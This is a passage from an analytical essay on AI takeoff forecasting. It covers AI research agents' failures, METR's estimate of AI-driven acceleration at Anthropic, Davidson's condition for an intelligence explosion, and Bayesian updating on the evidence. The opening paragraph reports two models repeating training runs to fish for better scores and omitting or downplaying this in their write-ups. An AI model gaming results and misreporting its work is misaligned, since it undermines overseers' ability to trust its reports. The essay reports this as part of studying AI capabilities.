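Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that used such an AI for research would have to pay people to check every result, which would cancel part of the time saved.

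A shortage of ideas doesn't fully explain the failure. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, the model still fell short of the original score. So did two newer models that had apparently memorised details of the paper during training. One of them, Fable 5.1, started to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra GPU time and web access. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers on a conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

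The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents' judgement was poor. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, but the agents discarded them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own AI reviewers were still rejecting the papers.

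Those AI reviewers may be the most important part of the experiment. Over some fifteen rounds of revision they never accepted a paper, and they raised many of the same complaints as the human experts. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers can train models against their verdicts, much as they do with Lean. Some of what now counts as judgement would then become checkable. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether theirs could recognise good research or would have rejected any paper.

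The same models had done much better in mathematics. Alpöge used Fable 5 to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the decades-old cycle double cover conjecture in an hour. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave Sol Ultra one of their two AI research questions, it wrote a poor paper, failing in much the same ways as Opus 4.8.

However, this compares AI's best results in mathematics with its results on questions that other people picked in advance. OpenAI's model made publishable progress on only about 9% of its October problems. An AI with a 9% chance of success on each of the three research tasks would still fail all three about 75% of the time. But the October problems were still open, while people had already answered the questions in the research tasks, so an AI equally good at both should have had a better than 9% chance on each task. The three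 failures are therefore some evidence that skill at proofs carries over only partly, but three tasks are too few to show how large the gap is.

Both tests have other weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, so its score may understate the capability available to Anthropic's own staff. The graders in the Kirgis study knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the research team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, had long doubted that runaway self-improvement would come soon. The team disclosed this and released the reviews for others to judge.

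The models have also improved since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. But when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried those two models and four others on ordinary office tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, none met the standard it sets for an employee.

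### What METR found at Anthropic

AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic, where people and AI work together. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people in the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment.

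The published case that the pace of progress has doubled rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The increase is also hard to see from outside the company. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one step up, with the Mythos model, and no other change in pace.

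METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. Progress can also accelerate without AI causing it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which were invented by people and work through a problem at length before they answer.

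Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

This is much better evidence about self-improvement than any theorem, because it concerns AI research itself. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which, like theorems, are the kind AI companies can most easily train for. If AI helped Anthropic mainly to raise scores on tasks that a program can check, the index could show a doubled pace while AI's judgement about research hardly improved.

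### How much work a doubled pace requires

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubled pace means that researchers' own work has sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI improves through better software and through more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress has to more than double its pace for overall progress to double. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to advance three times as fast, because its contribution must rise from a half to one and a half. If it used to supply two-thirds, it has to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 times for the required software speedup.

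Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter equally, and software progress rises with the square root of the work done. Progressing two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work. She raises the figure to about ten times because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

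Cotra stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain. Its agreement with the staff's figure may be luck, since people often overestimate how much a tool helps them. If the overall pace has risen only 1.4-fold, METR's figure for all developers, the same calculation gives about three times as much work, before any allowance for harder problems. Even a tenfold increase would not mean that AI can replace the researchers, because a person who writes code and runs experiments far faster may still be the one who chooses the experiments.

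Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the pace reaches twice its previous maximum and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

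### Davidson's condition for an explosion

Doubling the pace of research brings superintelligence closer, but research won't necessarily keep accelerating. According to Tom Davidson, software alone can drive an intelligence explosion only if software more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means how much useful AI work a company can get from a fixed stock of chips, and cumulative effort means all the research anyone has done so far.

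Suppose doubling cumulative effort multiplies software by 2^*r*. The condition is then that *r* is greater than 1. Doubling software requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. If AI does all the research, doubling the software also doubles the speed at which it works. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the last, so doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

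The table supposes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Effect on software of doubling the effort | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 4 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | × 2.3 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1 | × 2 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | × 1.7 | 1.19 | 2.4 years | 12 years |

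The third column is the same quantity as *b* in the AI Futures Project's model if research speeds up in proportion to software. Under that assumption, *r* was about 2 in the model behind *AI 2027* and about 0.8 in the median case of the December 2025 model, with only research taste improving.

Mathematics provides little evidence about *r*. A proof shows that AI can supply some kind of research effort, but *r* depends on how quickly further improvements to AI become harder to find. AI could become very good at the checkable parts of research, use up the gains available there and then improve more slowly. METR's observation that Anthropic has not yet run into strong diminishing returns is more relevant, but it covers about a year at roughly twice the old pace, and an explosion would have to continue far beyond that.

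The condition also assumes that research speeds up as much as software does. If experiments on a fixed stock of chips matter as much as thinking, as in Cotra's simple model, doubling the software makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, and the threshold for *r* rises from 1 to 2. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling would take 26% longer than the last instead of 11% less time, and the three-year explosion in the table would not happen. This is one way to state Erdil's doubt about a software-only singularity precisely.

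### What forecasters made of the evidence

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast five days after METR published. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold research speed-up. (Taking 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 gives the same result.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been below 4% in the group's most aggressive model, with Kokotajlo's settings. The group calculates that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, even though overall AI progress has been slower than in the scenario.

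Kokotajlo previously gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Now every forecaster in the group thinks one will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason they changed their forecast was the evidence from AI research in METR's report. OpenAI had also announced its Navier–Stokes proof and released hundreds of other mathematical results since their previous forecast, but these influenced them less. They posted their update ten days before the Riemann proof, so that result could not have influenced it.

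They estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

- Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the speed-up that staff report for their own work gives the middle of 2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks gives late 2027.
- A simple model of Davidson's gives some time in 2027, but only if a software-only singularity is possible.
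- Keeping only those simulations from the group's main model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

The last method gives the earliest date and deserves the most caution. It relies on simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability, so the model's structure may be wrong as well as its numbers. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The other methods mostly extend short trends, and several use Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker support than five independent estimates would be. The input is also uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a speed-up of 1.2 to 2.6.

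Research taste is the part of the forecast we can learn least about from proofs. In Ron Bodkin's model, assuming slower gains in judgement delays the forecast by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs taste equal to the best human's, and taste was the weakest area for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

Noam Brown, discussing the Navier–Stokes agents, told Patel that models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark the longer they think. Planning an experiment and interpreting its results are also reasoning, so the benefit of longer thinking should carry over to AI research. Experiments that must run one after another still take time, which is why Brown doubts a sudden hundredfold speed-up.

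How much this waiting matters depends on whether clever planning can replace experiments. If a third of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can shorten or skip, faster thinking can make the project at most three times as fast. But in Cotra's simple model, more thinking always helps, because researchers can get more from each experiment.

| Speed of thinking | Speed of research if a third of the time is unavoidable waiting | Speed of research in Cotra's simple model |
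|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 times | 32 times |

The two assumptions give similar results at a tenfold speed-up in thinking, which is roughly where Cotra puts Anthropic now, and METR's estimate is too imprecise to distinguish them. The results diverge only when AI makes thinking much faster than that. Mathematics can't show which assumption is right either, because proofs don't depend on experiments.

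## How far the results should move a forecast

Results in mathematics leave several premises of a takeoff forecast untested, but they can still change how probable a fast takeoff looks. The size of the change depends on how probable the 2026 results were if takeoff will be slow, compared with if it will be fast.

An observation refutes a forecast if it almost certainly would not have happened if the forecast were right. It weakens the forecast if it was less probable under that forecast than under a rival one. If it was equally probable under both, it doesn't favour either, however much it surprised people. Suppose that in early 2025 one forecaster who expected slow takeoff and another who expected fast takeoff had each given a 1 in 200 chance to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. A proof would have astonished them both, but it would not have been evidence for one view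 of takeoff over the other.

Growth that broke Christiano's rule about doublings would refute a forecast of slow takeoff in his sense, but no theorem could. A fast takeoff would be the outcome Christiano thought less likely, but it would not refute his forecast, because in 2022 he gave it a 30% chance.

In philosophy of science, confirmation theory is the study of how evidence supports hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the main approaches into three groups, based on a hypothesis's instances, its logical implications, or probabilities. Only the probabilistic approach is of much use here, because there has been no AI takeoff to serve as an instance and neither forecast logically implies anything about theorems.

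### Likelihood ratios and bits

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying by it turns old odds into new ones:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other, so probabilities of 75% and 25% give odds of 3 to 1. Since likelihood ratios multiply, their logarithms add, and these are usually taken to base 2 and measured in bits. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, each observation with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit. Two drops of about one percentage point can therefore require very different amounts of evidence, with a drop from 11% to 10% taking only about 0.15 bits and a drop from 1% to one in a million taking about 13.

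In the olympiad bet, Yudkowsky gave AI a 16% chance of winning gold and Christiano gave it 8%. AI won gold, so the likelihood ratio was 16 ÷ 8 = 2, or one bit in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour.

A bet between two low probabilities usually provides little evidence, because the event probably won't happen, and the forecaster who gave it the lower probability then gains very little. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, he could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. He would need about 20 independent bets like this to gain one bit on average. The table compares the olympiad bet with an invented one nearer to even odds, and with Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement in Patel's November debate, taking Kokotajlo's "higher than 50%" as 50%.

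| Event | Lower forecast | Higher forecast | Bits for the higher forecaster if it happens | Bits for the lower forecaster if it doesn't | Higher forecaster's average gain, if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Invented event | 33% | 67% | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Intelligence explosion before 2029 | 20% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.32 |

Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement should provide about six times as much evidence on average as the olympiad bet, though the actual amount depends on the outcome.

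Evidence that a forecaster predicts well is not equally strong evidence for his theory. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much and suggested raising it by about 5%, and Christiano largely agreed.

Christiano's statement about how he would change his mind is more useful because it concerns takeoff directly. He said that a gold medal might raise his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. That moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 1.2 bits. Since he gave the medal an 8% chance overall, these figures imply a 13% chance of it if takeoff would be fast and a little under 6% if it would be slow. His chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 2. He therefore thought a medal would be about as informative about the speed of takeoff as about when transformative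 AI would arrive, though he hedged all these numbers.

### A worked example

The results of 2026 are more direct evidence about timelines than about takeoff, so a calculation has to include both. Short or long timelines can each be combined with a slow or fast takeoff, and Cotra thinks the combination of short timelines and a slow takeoff is common.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone starts with the probabilities in the second column below, and that AI's mathematical results had a 30% chance of happening by now if timelines are short and a 3% chance if they are long, whether takeoff is fast or slow. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives the third column of percentages, which adds up to 11.1%. Dividing each product by that total gives the new probabilities.

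| Combination | Before | Chance of the results | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, slow takeoff | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 40.5% |
| Short timelines, fast takeoff | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 40.5% |
| Long timelines, slow takeoff | 50% | 3% | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| Long timelines, fast takeoff | 20% | 3% | 0.6% | 5.4% |

The probability of short timelines rises from 30% to 81%. The probability of a fast takeoff also rises, from 35% to about 46%, even though the results were no more probable in a fast takeoff than in a slow one with the same timelines. It rises only because the starting numbers gave a fast takeoff a 50% chance if timelines are short and about 29% if they are long.

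Without that link, a fast takeoff would have been 35% likely under both short and long timelines, and the results would not have changed its probability. If the link had run the other way, with a fast takeoff only 25% likely under short timelines but still 35% likely overall before the results, the results would have lowered the overall probability to about 28%. Forecasters disagree about whether early AI makes a fast takeoff more or less likely, so they disagree even about the direction of this indirect effect.

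The direct effect can be larger. The next table keeps the original starting probabilities and halves the chance of the results in one of the short-timeline combinations.

| Chance of the results if short and slow | Chance of the results if short and fast | Fast takeoff, before | Fast takeoff, after | Likelihood ratio, fast to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 46% | 1.6 |
| 15% | 30% | 35% | 58% | 2.5 |
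| 30% | 15% | 35% | 32% | 0.9 |

The same theorems can therefore be evidence for or against a fast takeoff, depending on whether early success in mathematics is more likely under a fast takeoff or a slow one, which is the point in dispute.

In this example, even if the results ruled out short timelines with a slow takeoff, the chance of a fast takeoff would rise only to 77%, because long timelines with a slow takeoff would still be possible.

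### Which takeoff makes early theorems more probable

Patel (2026) argues for a fast takeoff in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could come in 2027, and AI's success in mathematics was an important reason for the change.

Patel concedes that AI is best at well-defined problems and has shown little sign of asking deep questions. But he thinks this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of settled conjectures is worth less to them than a new concept. AI companies mainly want training recipes that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas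 thinks people could have invented two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI that is good at combining known ideas might make many such discoveries.

If Patel is right, success in mathematics should come shortly before a burst of progress in AI research, while AI still does little of the world's other work. That is close to what believers in fast takeoff expect. The weak point in his argument is again the cost of experiments.

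The results could also support slow-takeoff forecasts, because a slow takeoff gives more warning. To guard against hindsight, Aaronson imagines sending the news back twenty years and asks whether it would have looked like the start of a singularity. He is sure it would have. But the sceptics he remembers from that time contrasted such warning signs with an explosion that came from nowhere. By their reasoning, the theorems make it more likely that superintelligence is near, but less likely that takeoff will come without warning.

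Whether superintelligence arrives soon will also be evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has an 80% chance of arriving within a year of AI solving its first Millennium problem if takeoff is fast, and a 10% chance if takeoff is slow. If September 2027 passes without superintelligence, the likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5 in favour of a slow takeoff, or about 2.2 bits. By early December 2026 only three months had passed, too few to move a forecast much.

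How much such a delay should move a forecast depends on how strongly skill at proofs correlates with skill at AI research. If the correlation is strong, as Yudkowsky thinks, AI that solves Millennium problems should soon be improving itself very quickly, and each month without that rapid improvement is evidence against a fast takeoff. If the correlation is weak, the delay is little evidence against a fast takeoff, but the proofs were also little evidence for one.

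### Counting the evidence once

Multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for every theorem would make a forecaster far too confident, because the results of 2026 are not independent. Ten independent observations, each twice as probable in a fast takeoff, would have a combined ratio of 1,024 and raise a 35% chance of a fast takeoff to 99.8%. But the same few models produced most of the 2026 results, and after the October releases, further famous proofs were less surprising on any view. If a later proof was 60% likely in both kinds of takeoff, given everything already known, it should not change the forecast.

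The same caution applies to the mathematics results and METR's study of Anthropic, since both partly reflect the abilities of the same generation of models. Someone who has already shortened their timelines because of the theorems should shorten them less than they otherwise would when METR reports faster progress.

Forecasters can change their minds suddenly because of old evidence, so a sudden change doesn't show that the latest evidence was strong. Mowshowitz thinks many of the people who revised their forecasts in November were making up for their failure to revise earlier. He asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. Patel changed his mind in three months, but some of the evidence that moved him, such as the olympiad medals, was over a year old.

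### Rescuing a forecast by changing an assumption

A gradualist who didn't expect these theorems can keep the slow forecast and give up another belief instead. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in the early twentieth century that scientists can always do this, because every test of a theory relies on further assumptions. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that probability theory limits this freedom, because scientists can calculate how much their belief in each hypothesis should change even when they can only test the hypotheses together.

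One possible assumption is that proving famous theorems requires about as much ability as doing most people's jobs. If that is true and takeoff is slow, AI should already have changed the economy by the time it proves such theorems. Suppose that a year of famous proofs in an ordinary-looking economy has a 1% chance if both are true and a 20% chance otherwise. Suppose also that slow takeoff has a prior probability of 65%, whether or not the assumption is true. These numbers are invented too.

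| Belief in the assumption, before | Belief in the assumption, after | Slow takeoff, before | Slow takeoff, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 65% | 60% |
| 50% | 28% | 65% | 49% |
| 90% | 77% | 65% | 21% |

Whether gradualists can fairly keep their forecast by dropping the assumption that mathematical ability is closely tied to economic effects depends on how strongly they held it before the results. Someone who always doubted it loses little by dropping it, but someone who was 90% sure of it can't fairly drop it now and leave the forecast unchanged. Christiano's 2021 remark that an olympiad gold could come well before massive economic impact suggests that he didn't tie the two closely. But olympiad problems are far easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and he made no such statement about research mathematics.

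Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff also revise their assumptions. *AI 2027* describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to roughly 75%. At 65%, they calculated, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, which is still only about a year and a half. Delaying the takeoff while still expecting it to be fast is reasonable, because the 2025 predictions concerned events before the takeoff and so hardly tested its speed.

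Christiano doubted that a single observation would usually decide such disputes. Worldviews, he wrote, don't usually "get falsified so much as modestly undermined". In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed events he thought more likely if Christiano was right, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he preferred milder tests, such as training runs costing $1 billion, which he probably thought more likely than Yudkowsky did.

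Modest evidence can still add up. Five independent observations, each 1.5 times as probable in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, would lower a 65% chance of a slow takeoff to about 20%. Such observations are hard to find, because they must be independent of each other and the two sides must expect different outcomes.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts

World output fits the definitions best, but a bet on it is hard to settle. Christiano offered to bet on whether output would grow by more than 10% in each of four consecutive years before 2045, which he gave a 25% chance. He suggested that Yudkowsky could win early if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but on Yudkowsky's view there would be little time left to collect by then.

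The research speed-up should give an earlier signal. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) track AI's help with coding by subtracting 1 from the speed-up (a speed-up of 1 means no help) and measuring how long the remainder takes to double. The same method works for AI progress as a whole. In one set of simulations, Lifland and colleagues assumed an overall speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, so the remainder grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every three months. At that rate, the speed-up would reach almost 3.5 by May 2027. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the doublings soon took longer, a slow takeoff would look more likely.

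Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also considers the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. He shows that growth can't become infinite at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Suppose each generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply AI's ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Ability rises 1,024-fold in a year. If the multipliers keep doubling, growth is faster than any steady exponential, but ability never becomes infinite. That takeoff would still be fast, so a constant generation time would rule out only the most explosive version.

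AI's share of AI research is also worth comparing with its share of other work. Patel reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In his interview with Christiano, Patel asked why AI revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Rapid research progress with lagging sales is more likely in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, although price competition could also hold sales back.

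| Observation | More probable if takeoff is slow | More probable if takeoff is fast | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of economic doublings | Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one | Output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling before it | The figures may come too late |
| Gap between leading laboratories | Rivals stay within months of each other | One company pulls far ahead as AI takes over its research | Theft can close a gap, and companies can time their announcements |
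| Growth of the research speed-up | Each doubling of the part above 1 takes longer | Doublings keep coming every few months, or sooner | Companies withhold data, as METR found at Anthropic |
| Generation time | Stays at months | Falls to weeks, then days | Growth can be very fast without such a fall |
| AI's share of AI research and of other work | Both rise together | AI does nearly all AI research but little else | Companies decide what counts as work that AI leads |
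| AI companies' sales | Rise along with AI's abilities | Lag far behind them | Price cuts, or companies keeping their best models to themselves |
| Pace of physical technology | Rises before AI can replace scientists | Changes little until AI is superhuman | New inventions take time to show up in statistics |
| Time from the first Millennium problem to superintelligence | Several years | About a year or less | Skill at proofs may not carry over to AI research |
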